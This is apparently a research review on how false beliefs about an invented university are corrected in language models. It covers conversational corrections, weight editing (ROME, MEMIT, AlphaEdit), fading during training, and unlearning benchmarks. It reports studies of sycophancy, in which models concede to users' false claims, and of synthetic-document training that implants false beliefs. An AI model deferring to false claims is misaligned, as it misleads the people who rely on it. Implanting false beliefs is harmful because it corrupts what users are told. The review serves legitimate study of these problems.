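Tran's probe readings also bear on the momentary belief that Yang and Jia measured. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading from a probe fitted to the first answers rose both when the model stuck to a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it seemed to follow whichever answer the model was giving. The pattern held up on new questions in Llama 3 8B as well, but not in four other models, so it may not be general.

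An empty objection and a stated alternative may work through different parts of the model. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), when a user only asks "Are you sure?", a distinct set of attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) suppresses the original answer and promotes a revised one. But Tran asked for brief answers, which may make empty objections look worse than they are. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even an empty objection helps models correct themselves if they can reason before answering.

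Telling a model that it is wrong, without giving it the correct answer, helps only if the model has something to work from. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared models that had the original source text with models that had only a condensed memory of it. With the source restored, a vague "something is off" worked about as well as a pointer to the exact error, and the models got almost every arithmetic problem and 76 to 82 percent of the logic problems right. Without the source, only giving the models the correct answer helped, and it helped only partly.

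Implanted beliefs fit this pattern in part. Slocum and colleagues pasted a full description of the SDF technique into the system prompt of their trained models, and belief in the false facts did not fall. The description covered how someone might have deceived the model, but not what is true. The simulated web search, which supplied the truth, lowered belief substantially. The debates fit the pattern less clearly, because Claude's arguments were specific and still mostly failed. Perhaps models give more weight to a text that looks like a reference source than to an opponent in an argument.

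Telling a model the truth does not always correct its false belief. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, studied false beliefs about what the user had just asked for. A warning that named the true topic of the request restored it in only 3 percent of answers, compared with 4 percent for a vague warning, even though the correct request was in the prompt all along. The result provides little evidence about beliefs in a fabricated university, but it shows that a specific correction does not always work better than a vague one.

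A user can correct a wrong founding year for Harrowmere by giving the original one, but if the error is treating the university as real, there is no correct answer to replace it with. "Harrowmere does not exist" is more informative than "that's wrong", but it gives the model no other university to name, and Tran's experiments don't include this kind of message. A user could also list the universities that do exist in the region, which would give the model an alternative and something to check against, but whether this works better than the denial alone has not been tested.

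### Concession and revision

A model that replies, "You're right, I apologise for the confusion," may have revised its view of Harrowmere or may only be agreeing with the user, and the wording is a poor guide to which. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that, across five languages, models often obscure their disagreement with hedges and affirmative phrases, so a reply that sounds like agreement may still contain a correction.

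Models appear to soften their verdicts for the person they are talking to. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgements of personal conduct with their replies to users, which were more agreeable or more evasive. Training for a friendly tone can have a similar effect on factual questions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), this training raised errors by 11 percentage points when users stated false beliefs.

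But politeness can't fully explain why models give in to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models deferred to a user's false factual claims even when doing so could not win approval. The models also revised their answers in response to other sources, more so when the information seemed better supported, and both kinds of revision relied on some of the same internal components. On this account, a model that gives in has updated on the user's word, but far too readily. This evidence is closer to the Harrowmere case than the verdicts on conduct are, because it concerns facts. It also suggests that training a model to resist false claims from users may make it resist true corrections too.

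In either case, the change lasts only as long as the conversation, since messages do not alter the weights. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) reports this in six commercial systems, though with harmful text rather than false facts. After the systems wrote justifications of digital abuse, the researchers told them in the same conversation that the text was harmful, and the systems acknowledged the criticism. The researchers then sent the same requests in fresh sessions, on the same day and a week later, and 96 to 100 percent of the requests produced such text again. The preprint has not yet passed peer review, but the result is what one would expect if the weights stay the same.

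Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied the reverse case, in which a user talks a model out of a true answer about a real thing. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They pressed a particular wrong answer on it for up to four turns, saved the conversation when the model switched to that answer, and tried several continuations from there.

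Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions. When the researchers asked those 300 again, it answered 8 percent correctly in the same conversation and 89 percent in a fresh one. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave in almost as often, on 62 of 67 questions, but returned to the right answer every time they asked again in the same conversation. A test that counted only how often each model gave in would have missed this difference.

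These comparisons are imperfect because the follow-up questions differed in wording. A stricter test on 46 of Llama's concessions kept the wording of the final question fixed. Llama answered correctly 16 times when it could see the full conversation, and 42 times when the earlier exchange contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference. A wrong or missing answer also does not always mean that the model still agrees with the false claim. Of 126 replies from five models that could see the full conversation, 68 were correct, 36 hedged or declined to answer, and only 20 explicitly repeated the false claim.

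In Dutta and colleagues' experiment, the truth was stored in the weights and usually came back once the pressure stopped. SDF trains a falsehood into the weights, so by the same reasoning the false belief should return in the next conversation after a user corrects it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this with an invented entity. One could do so by training a model to believe in Harrowmere, having a user correct it until it agrees, and then continuing from that point in several ways.

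To test whether a model has accepted a correction or only agreed out of politeness, the experimenter has to ask an indirect question in the same conversation, such as the one about student beds. If the model still counts Harrowmere's students, it has agreed with the correction without revising its belief. Returning to the claim in a new conversation doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the correction leaves the weights unchanged and the model would start over in either case.

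A correction can outlast the conversation if the system saves notes for later sessions, but those notes may also contain the original claim. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that correcting the stored notes worked better than taking a claim back in conversation.

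## Can knowledge editing overwrite a fabricated fact?

Direct weight editing is meant to change the stored fact, which a correction in conversation cannot do because it leaves the weights unchanged. A developer computes a small change to a few chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer about one subject, without training it on any documents. If this worked on Harrowmere University, the developer could correct the model's answer about the city where the university was founded without affecting the rest of the model.

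### Where a model recalls a fact

Editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, written (*s*, *r*, *o*). For Harrowmere, *s* could be "Harrowmere University", *r* "was founded in the city of" and *o* "Hull". An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of a model that supplies the object by testing 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first ran the model normally and recorded its activations. Then they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restored the activations at one layer and one token to their recorded values, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

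The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at the last token of the name in layer 15, a middle layer, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and little came from the attention heads.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat one matrix in the feed-forward part, *W*, as a store of keys and values. The key, *k*, is the list of numbers that enters the matrix at the end of the subject's name, and it identifies the subject. The value, *Wk*, is the list that comes out, and it holds the information retrieved about that subject. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

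### One edit to Harrowmere

Suppose a research team's profile of Harrowmere says it was founded in Bristol, but the team has trained a model on documents that say Hull. To correct the model, the team uses Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues based on this account of memory.

The team first computes the key by giving the model 50 short random openings, each followed by "Harrowmere University", and averaging the numbers that enter *W* at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

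Next, still without changing any weights, the team searches for a list of numbers *v* to represent being founded in Bristol. When *v* replaces the layer's output at that token, the model should complete "Harrowmere University was founded in the city of" with "Bristol". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Harrowmere University is a", so that the model does not start treating the university as another kind of thing.

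The last step changes the matrix so that Harrowmere's key returns the new value:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

*Ŵ* is the edited matrix. *Wk* is the old value, so *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the new and old values, and Λ is this difference divided by a single number. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix *C* describes which directions keys generally use. The team estimates it once as *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are keys taken from Wikipedia text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k* gives exactly *v*. The method is named for the added term, which is a column times a row and therefore a matrix of rank one.

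*C* limits the damage to other facts. For any other key *q*, the edit adds the same gap, *v* − *Wk*, scaled by

(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*q* / (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*

Suppose a key has only two numbers, one for what all universities share and one for what is specific to Harrowmere. Harrowmere's key is (1, 1) and another university's is (1, 0). If the edit ignored *C*, the other university would receive half of the change, because half of Harrowmere's key overlaps with its own. Now suppose *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because many keys use the shared direction. Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), which gives more weight to what is specific to Harrowmere, but the other university still receives 0.25 / 1.25, or a fifth of the change.

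Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements about mostly real things, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each separately. After editing, the new object almost always had a higher probability than the old one, and this held for 96 percent of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct object was still more probable 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing.

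The edits work in only one direction. After the edit to Harrowmere, the model may say that the university was founded in Bristol but fail to name it when asked which universities were founded there. That question has a different subject, so it needs its own edit.

### Many edits at once

A profile of Harrowmere contains dozens of statements, and a developer may want to correct many fabrications over the life of a model. MEMIT, a follow-up to ROME by some of the same researchers, computes many edits together and spreads them over several layers. For each layer, it balances the new facts against the old ones. In the form it takes when edits arrive in batches, the change to *W* is

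Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ + *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of the facts in the current batch, and *R* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁ is the gap between their new values *V*₁ and the old ones. *K*ₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, and *K*₀ contains the keys of facts that should not change. MEMIT keeps changes to the facts in *K*₀ small but does not prevent them, so the damage can build up from batch to batch.

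Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this damage by allowing only changes that leave the outputs for *K*₀ untouched. They estimate *K*₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix *P* then removes from every edit whatever lies outside those directions:

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

The identity matrix *I* keeps the change from growing too large. In theory Δ*K*₀ = 0, so the edited matrix gives the same values for all the protected keys. In practice Δ*K*₀ is only approximately zero, because real keys use every direction at least slightly and the team has to set a cutoff below which a direction counts as unused.

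The table gives Fang and colleagues' results after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Method | New object preferred | Same, reworded prompts | Correct object kept for similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 8 | 11 | 89 |
| ROME | 64 | 61 | 49 |
| MEMIT | 66 | 65 | 52 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 94 | 68 |

AlphaEdit clearly does best, but its score in the last column still falls from 89 to 68 percent. Its guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and the keys of similar subjects may lie partly in the directions it treats as free. The gap between methods also depends on the model, since on the older GPT-J, MEMIT reached 99 percent in the first column too.

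Later work found a limit to the number of edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new object only 48 to 49 percent of the time. The test compares two objects, so a model with no information about either would score about 50 percent. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J's score had returned to 98 percent, but they could not tell whether the model had recovered or the evaluation was faulty. Llama 3 8B recovered only partly, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

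AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models after only 2,000 edits, scoring 49 percent on Phi-3 and 45 percent on Gemma 2, though it reached almost 100 percent on Qwen2.5. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the failures come from differences in how these models arrange or rescale the outputs of their layers. A developer therefore can't assume an edit that works on one model will work on another.

They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores were excellent. A model could assign "Bristol" a higher probability than "Hull" and still be unable to write a usable paragraph about Harrowmere. A fault in the published text-generation code caused part of the problem, but repairing it helped only the unedited models. They could not determine whether the editing or another fault caused the rest.

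### Adding a fact and replacing one

When a model fabricates a fact about an invented entity, it may have no stored fact for an edit to replace. If Harrowmere never appeared in the model's training data, an edit that gives it a founding city adds a new fact. If the model has learned "Hull" from a few documents, the edit has to replace an existing fact, though perhaps a weakly learned one. After SDF on 40,000 documents, "Hull" may be much more firmly established.

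*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales et al., 2024) compared adding facts with replacing them, though for real things that a model did or did not know about. After each edit, the model wrote two articles, one about the subject of the edit and one about something closely related. When the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the second article was about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower stands. A smaller model, trained largely on GPT-4's ratings, scored the articles from 1 to 7.

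Adding a new fact was slightly easier than replacing a true fact the model had learned with a false one. But articles written after an addition were less consistent with other established facts about the subject, perhaps because the model hadn't learned those facts either. When the model already gave a wrong answer, replacing it generally worked better than adding a new fact. Replacing a wrong answer is the closest case to correcting "Hull", except that these wrong answers came from ordinary training and concerned real subjects. These differences were too small to change how the methods compared.

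Rosati and colleagues counted only 8 percent of the CounterFact samples for GPT-J, and 18 percent for Llama 2 7B, as replacing something the model already knew. High scores on that dataset may therefore be weaker evidence of overwriting than they seem. The count depends on what one considers knowledge, however, since the unedited GPT-J preferred the true object over the false one in about 84 percent of Meng and colleagues' tests. A model can prefer the right answer to a wrong one and still not produce it in an article.

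The articles also showed that an edit can disturb other facts about its subject. In Llama 2 7B, ROME raised the score for agreement with the edit from 2.2 to 5.4, but lowered the score for other facts about the subject from 3.5 to 1.9. MEMIT had almost the same effect. In one case, MEMIT changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia, and the model then described a Russian cosplayer of that name, born in the 1980s. The related article still reflected the original Guimard. An edit to Harrowmere could similarly produce a second Harrowmere with a different founder and different courses, which would not show up in a test of the city alone.

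ROME takes its key from the end of an entity's name, which for Harrowmere is the word "University". If the model has rarely or never seen the full name, the key may resemble that of any university, in which case the edit would also affect other universities. After training on many documents containing the name, the key should be more distinctive. These predictions follow from the formula, but none of these studies measured them on invented names.

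For an error of existence, the penalty on changes to "Harrowmere University is a" works against the correction. The penalty is meant to preserve how the model describes the subject, so an edit to the founding city will tend not to change whether the model treats Harrowmere as real or fictional. A developer could edit existence itself, with "fictional" as the new object, but the search for *v* would then have to make the model call Harrowmere fictional while keeping its description of Harrowmere nearly the same. The developer would have to weaken or drop the penalty, which would also reduce the protection against side effects.

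### What happens when people use the edited fact

A model may complete the edited sentence with the new answer but still return to the old one in conversation. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to make 50 successful edits in Llama 2 7B Chat, each replacing a true fact with a false one. GPT-4 then played a user who approached the edited fact through related topics without revealing the new answer, and people checked the dialogues.

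In 38 percent of the samples, the model gave the new answer and later returned to the original one. In another 22 percent, it took back the new answer without settling on either. One edit attributed the novel *Misery* to Richard Dawkins but left the model's other information about him unchanged. The model's answers about the book became confused when the conversation turned to his work as a biologist.

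In eight dialogues, or 16 percent of the samples, the model described a real entity as fictional. For example, it called the actress Ellie Kemper a character played by someone else. An edit can therefore disturb a model's beliefs about what exists, even when the edit concerns something else. The exact rate is unreliable because there were so few dialogues and the model made things up easily, but a developer who edits Harrowmere should also run the entity cloze on real universities.

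Edits failed even more often when the user openly doubted the new answer. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave the new answer to almost every direct prompt after a ROME or MEMIT edit. When the user raised doubts, it gave that answer only 17 percent of the time with ROME and 24 percent with MEMIT. The edits in these tests were false, so the user's doubts favoured the truth, whereas if a developer restored Bristol, a user's doubts about it would favour the fabrication.

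In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether editing could replace a model's false answers with true ones, as a correction must. They had noticed that common editing datasets include many questions that the model already answers correctly. On three such datasets, the unedited Llama 2 7B was right 37 to 61 percent of the time. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, uses only questions that a model got wrong, about 2,000 for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every model therefore starts at zero, and any correct answer after editing is a gain. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and concern real things.

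The gains were smaller than the older datasets suggested. A form of finetuning that had scored nearly 100 percent on those datasets corrected only about 60 percent of the errors in two of the models, and MEMIT's score dropped similarly. ROME did somewhat better than MEMIT. The two best methods leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a separate store of corrections, and the other method places the right fact in the context.

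Success on the original question rarely carried over to other questions. If an edit changes the model's answer about who OpenAI's chief scientist is, the model should also give the new scientist's country of birth when asked where the chief scientist was born. For most methods, the edited models answered such multi-step questions worse than the unedited ones. The edits also changed answers that should have stayed the same. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, most methods, including ROME and MEMIT, preserved fewer than 40 percent of the model's answers to other questions about the same subject. Correcting Harrowmere's founding city might therefore also change the model's answer about its founding year.

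Huang and colleagues also challenged the corrected answers for up to ten turns. Llama 2 7B soon dropped them, as in Ma and colleagues' tests, but ROME and MEMIT edits held up well in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Facts supplied only in the context were more easily overturned, although they had scored well on the original question. The weakness that Ma and colleagues found is therefore partly due to the models they used.

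The 2024 tests used models that are now outdated, and AlphaEdit appeared only late that year. Slocum and colleagues later applied AlphaEdit to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, to implant their 24 false facts, most of them about real things. Since a single triple cannot express a detailed story, they turned each clause of the universe context into a short claim and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite it as a subject with an old and a new object. The model often learned one aspect or consequence of the story but did not connect it to the rest. It seldom used the implanted facts in related tasks, and it gave them up when challenged. SDF did much better on both.

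So a newer editor and a larger model did not solve the problem of depth. The edits in Huang and colleagues' test may have held up because they corrected errors about real things, and other facts stored in the model supported the new answers. Slocum and colleagues' edits were false, so they conflicted with other stored facts. If a model has only lightly learned a fabrication about Harrowmere, it may store little that supports or conflicts with a correction, and Ma and colleagues found that less popular facts are easier to edit robustly. After SDF, though, the model would also have learned about Harrowmere's professors in Hull and its place in the history of the port, which would support the answer "Hull". This remains a prediction, because none of these studies tried to remove an SDF belief by direct weight editing.

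Reversing a ROME edit may be easier than removing something a model learned from documents, because the edit leaves a recognisable trace. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify the edited layer, and the edited matrix to identify the relation. A developer who suspected that someone had used ROME to insert Harrowmere's founding city could look for such a trace. SDF would not leave the same trace, because it changes many matrices at once.

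### Which other beliefs should change?

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) argues that edit requests are often unclear, so an edited model's bad answers to related questions may not be the fault of the editing method. An edit specifies a new answer to one question but not what should follow from it. For example, if an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, it doesn't settle whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. There is therefore no agreed standard for judging the edited model's other answers.

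Denying a fact leaves it especially unclear what is true instead. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places. Similarly, if Harrowmere University does not exist, someone may have invented the whole place, the campus may be real but belong to another university, or Harrowmere may have closed years ago. Each possibility has different consequences for the university's professors, buildings and supposed students.

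Hase and colleagues add that an edit usually comes without a source or any evidence. Someone told that Harrowmere is imaginary would want to know who says so before deciding how much else to doubt. It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes, because a language model can write from many points of view. If a model has learned to describe Harrowmere both as a novelist would and as a school-leaver would, the edit may need to change only one of these descriptions.

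They then built a case in which the right consequences are known. They used names and properties from Wikidata to generate a text corpus about a hypothetical world with 100,000 true facts, in which some properties depend on others. For example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on this corpus alone, so it had no other source of knowledge about the named people and places.

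For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model, which computes how probable each fact should be in the light of the evidence. If *a* is a possible place of education and *b* an occupation, the probability of *b* after an edit is

*p*(*b*) = Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) · *p*(*a*)

The sum is over all possible places of education *a*, *p*(*a*) is the probability of each after the edit, and *p*(*b* | *a*) is how common occupation *b* is among people educated there.

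The same calculation works for Harrowmere. Suppose that, in its invented world, 80 percent of universities founded in Bristol teach marine engineering, compared with 10 percent of those founded in Hull. A model that is 95 percent sure of Hull, and gives the other 5 percent to Bristol, should think it about 14 percent likely that Harrowmere teaches the subject. After an edit that reverses those two figures, the probability should be

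0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765

or about 77 percent. The edit says nothing about courses, but a coherent model would change its estimate anyway.

Hase and colleagues edited a model with a rank-one LoRA update instead of ROME. It gave the new answer to the edited question every time, but when the answer to a dependent question should also have changed, it gave the right one only 1 percent of the time. In one example, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates was educated. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answers did not reflect this.

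The test is close to an invented case because the facts the model learned were all made up, although the names came from real entries. Its main weakness is that the model was tiny and trained on stilted sentences. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. Huang and colleagues' results on multi-step questions suggest the same conclusion for larger models, but those models sometimes answered correctly before the edit, apparently from memory.

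Evaluators can answer this critique by stating which consequences they expect. Slocum and colleagues do this with the universe context, a description of the imagined world. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, it is not obvious whether the length of the Earth's year changes, but the universe context can specify this. Specifying consequences is easier for invented entities than for real ones, because the team that wrote Harrowmere's profile decides what is true there. The team can specify that moving the founding to Bristol changes the region and the name of the local newspaper but not the founder or the year. Judges can then score each answer without guessing what a reasonable person would conclude.

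This makes the test fair but gives the editing method no more information. The evaluator knows that the newspaper should change, but the edit contains only the university, the relation and the new city. Slocum and colleagues tried supplying the missing consequences as further edits, and the model still failed to connect them. The obvious alternative is to train the model further on documents that explain how the facts are related.

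Hase and colleagues suggest inducing errors in a model and then correcting them, as one would with Harrowmere, but warn that the outcome may depend on how the errors were introduced. A correction that removes a founding city inserted with ROME may therefore fail on one the model learned from thousands of documents. To test a denial of existence, the evaluator would also have to specify its consequences, such as that the region has one fewer university and that nobody needs to house Harrowmere's students. An edit specifying only that Harrowmere is fictional would not supply those consequences to ROME or AlphaEdit.

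## Does further training remove a fabricated fact?

A developer who cannot correct a model's false belief in Harrowmere University by editing a few weights can train the model further. The developer can train it on unrelated text in the hope that the fabrication fades, train it on documents that state the truth, or use unlearning, which trains it not to produce the fabrication. At best, unrelated text and unlearning leave the model with no information about Harrowmere, so only the true documents can add the information that the university does not exist.

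### Waiting for the fact to fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used invented entities to measure how facts fade. They resumed the original training of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added short passages written by GPT-4 about subjects such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same words, and some ten times in different words. The repeats came 100 training steps apart. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a batch of text.

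At every step, the team checked how probable the model found the right ending of certain test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and some combined several of its statements. The probability jumped after each appearance of the passage and then sank. To track the decline, let ℓ₀ be the log-probability of the right ending before the first appearance, ℓₘ its peak after the last one, and ℓₜ its value *t* steps after the peak. The share of the gain that remains is

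*R*(*t*) = (ℓₜ − ℓ₀) / (ℓₘ − ℓ₀)

This has the same form as persistence, except that it uses the log-probability of a phrase instead of a belief rate. The share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* · log(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

The constant *a* sets how fast the fabrication fades. For example, if the logarithm is base 10 and *a* is 0.2, the model loses a fifth of what it gained between step 1 and step 10. The next fifth takes 90 steps, the one after that 900, and the last one 90,000. The fabrication therefore fades quickly at first and then very slowly.

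Passages repeated word for word mostly faded faster than reworded ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, about a third of the way through the training that Chang and colleagues examined, *a* was 0.25 for identical passages and 0.21 for reworded ones when the test sentence came from the passage. It was 0.20 and 0.15 when the test sentence combined several statements. SDF uses varied documents, so a belief in Harrowmere that came from SDF should fade relatively slowly. The model's inferences about the university might even last longer than its ability to recite the founding year.

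A fact also stops fading if it reappears in the training text soon enough. Chang and colleagues suggest that the gains from each appearance add up if the intervals between appearances are shorter than some threshold, and that the model never learns the fact if they are longer. A developer who hopes that Harrowmere will fade therefore has to keep it out of the later training text.

### Why strange facts lasted longer

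In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, a Google DeepMind workshop paper, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked whether some kinds of fact last longer than others. They mainly used PaLM-8B, an older Google model, and inserted false facts while it trained on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses.

The Outlandish dataset contained five facts about real things that conflict with common knowledge. In one, mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each fact had four to six keywords that made no sense in context, such as "Uranus", "79" and "toilet", and the researchers wrote at least 200 rewordings of each fact. For comparison, they also put the same keywords into a mundane text where they made sense, and into a text with its words in random order.

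PaLM retained the conflicting facts longest and forgot the mundane and jumbled texts much faster. After 200 presentations, it still recalled the conflicting facts 10,000 steps later, and after only ten presentations it still predicted some of the keywords. Presenting them once every 1,200 steps was enough for perfect recall.

It's unclear why a text that agrees with everything the model knows should fade sooner than one about a space toilet. Sun and colleagues compare the result to human memory, in which people retain moderately novel experiences best, but this analogy doesn't explain what happens in the weights. They also found that cancelling the largest fifth of the weight changes caused by a conflicting fact made the model lose the fact, whereas cancelling the smallest 90 percent left it in place. These changes were almost unrelated in direction to those from the Alpaca training (a cosine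 similarity of 0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means none in common), so the later training hardly disturbed the few weights that the fact depended on.

This explains why the conflicting facts last, but not why the others fade quickly. Perhaps a mundane text changes the weights only a little, because the model already assigns its words fairly high probability, and changes them in directions that ordinary training also changes them. A jumbled text may fade because no meaning connects its words. Both explanations are guesses.

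Harrowmere doesn't clearly belong with any of these texts. The claim that it opened as a university in 1921 is mundane because it contradicts nothing, but the name is new to the model. Sun and colleagues also tested keyword recall, not belief, so a model could complete the sentence about mammals with "Uranus" and still give their true origin in a biology answer. Their results may conflict less with Chang and colleagues' than they seem to. In the Outlandish experiments, forgetting was fast at first and then appeared to level off, as a logarithmic decline also does when plotted on a linear scale.

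Sun and colleagues did find a way to erase the conflicting facts. Every 500 steps, they compared the weights with those from 500 steps earlier, kept the largest 15 percent of the changes and undid the rest:

*w*(new) = *w*(500 steps ago) + *M* · Δ*w*

Here Δ*w* is the change in each weight, and *M* is 1 for the changes that were kept and 0 for the others. The model's recall of the keywords fell almost to zero, while its performance on Alpaca barely dropped. The method worked whether the false fact appeared every 800 steps or about every 25. Presumably the main task caused most of the large changes, since the model saw far more of it, and the effects of the false fact were among the small ones.

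The method is closer to a filter than to a correction, because the developer has to apply it while the model is training on the false fact. Someone who discovers months later that a model believes in Harrowmere could use the method only by going back to the weights from before that training and repeating it.

### How a new fact leaks into other answers

A fabrication can also affect answers about other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, a follow-up by much of the same group, studied this with a larger Outlandish dataset of 1,320 texts. One text linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The team calls this priming and measures it as

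priming = average of *P*(keyword after training) / *P*(keyword before training)

The average covers prompts that are on the same theme but have no logical connection to the text, such as other questions about colours. A score of 1 means nothing leaked.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while more likely ones hardly did. This pattern appeared after just three presentations of a text. The study did not measure how long priming lasts, so it is unclear whether it fades along with the fact.

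Sun and colleagues reduced priming in two ways, and the model still remembered the text in both cases. First, they rewrote the text so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word, which cut the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM-2 and 50 percent in two other models. Second, they discarded the largest 8 percent of the weight changes, which cut the score by 96 percent in PaLM-2. The team cannot yet explain why the second method works. It is nearly the reverse of the 2024 method, which kept the largest changes and removed the fact.

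Priming matters for corrections because they are also new training text. A model that treats Harrowmere University as real gives "fictional" a low probability after "Harrowmere University is". Training on the denial could therefore make the model more likely to call real universities fictional. If the result for colours carries over, documents that first explain who made Harrowmere up, and why, would cause less of this error than a denial alone.

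### Training on documents that state the truth

Training on true documents is the most direct remedy, but the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments on implanting beliefs. Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor synthetic documents in different ways to find out what makes them persuasive. Direct statements of the claim and consistency across documents mattered most. Realism and signs of credibility mattered much less, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat.

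Documents meant to correct the belief that Harrowmere exists should probably follow the same rules. Each should state outright that the university does not exist, and all should give the same account of where the name came from. An obituary of the hoaxer, a newspaper's correction and a guide to the region's real universities could all do this. If the mistake is only about the founding year, the documents can simply give 1874 instead of 1921.

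There is reason to expect further training to remove a fabricated fact. SDF can override what a model learned in its original training, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, so it should also be able to override a belief that came from SDF. Wang and colleagues' models also learned true news about as well as false claims. But these results concern real things, and the models had not recently trained on thousands of documents supporting the opposite view.

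The correction may also fade. If later training weakens the denial faster than it weakens the original belief, the model will believe in Harrowmere again, even if that training never mentions it. A developer can check for this by training the corrected model on unrelated text and then measuring persistence again.

### Teaching a model to forget invented authors

Researchers developed unlearning largely for privacy, so that a company could remove a person's details from a model without retraining it from scratch. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test of unlearning that uses invented people. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

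GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. In its first attempts, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, often in August, and their book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers". To make the profiles more varied, researchers set each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance, and drew words for the titles from real books. They then trained two small models for five passes through all 4,000 questions and answers. The overlap between Llama 2 7B's answers and the correct ones rose from 36 to 98 percent.

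The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. It must keep what it knows about the others, about real authors and about the world in general.

To judge success, Maini and colleagues trained another copy of the model only on the authors it should keep. An unlearned model should be indistinguishable from this copy, which has never met the forgotten authors. For each question about them, the team computes a truth ratio:

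truth ratio = average *P*(wrong answer)^(1/*n*) / *P*(right answer, reworded)^(1/*n*)

The exponent adjusts for answer length, where *n* is the number of tokens. In one example, the right answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and a wrong one is that she writes romance. If the adjusted probabilities were 0.4 for the right answer and 0.1 on average for the wrong ones, the ratio would be 0.25, which suggests that the model still retains her genre.

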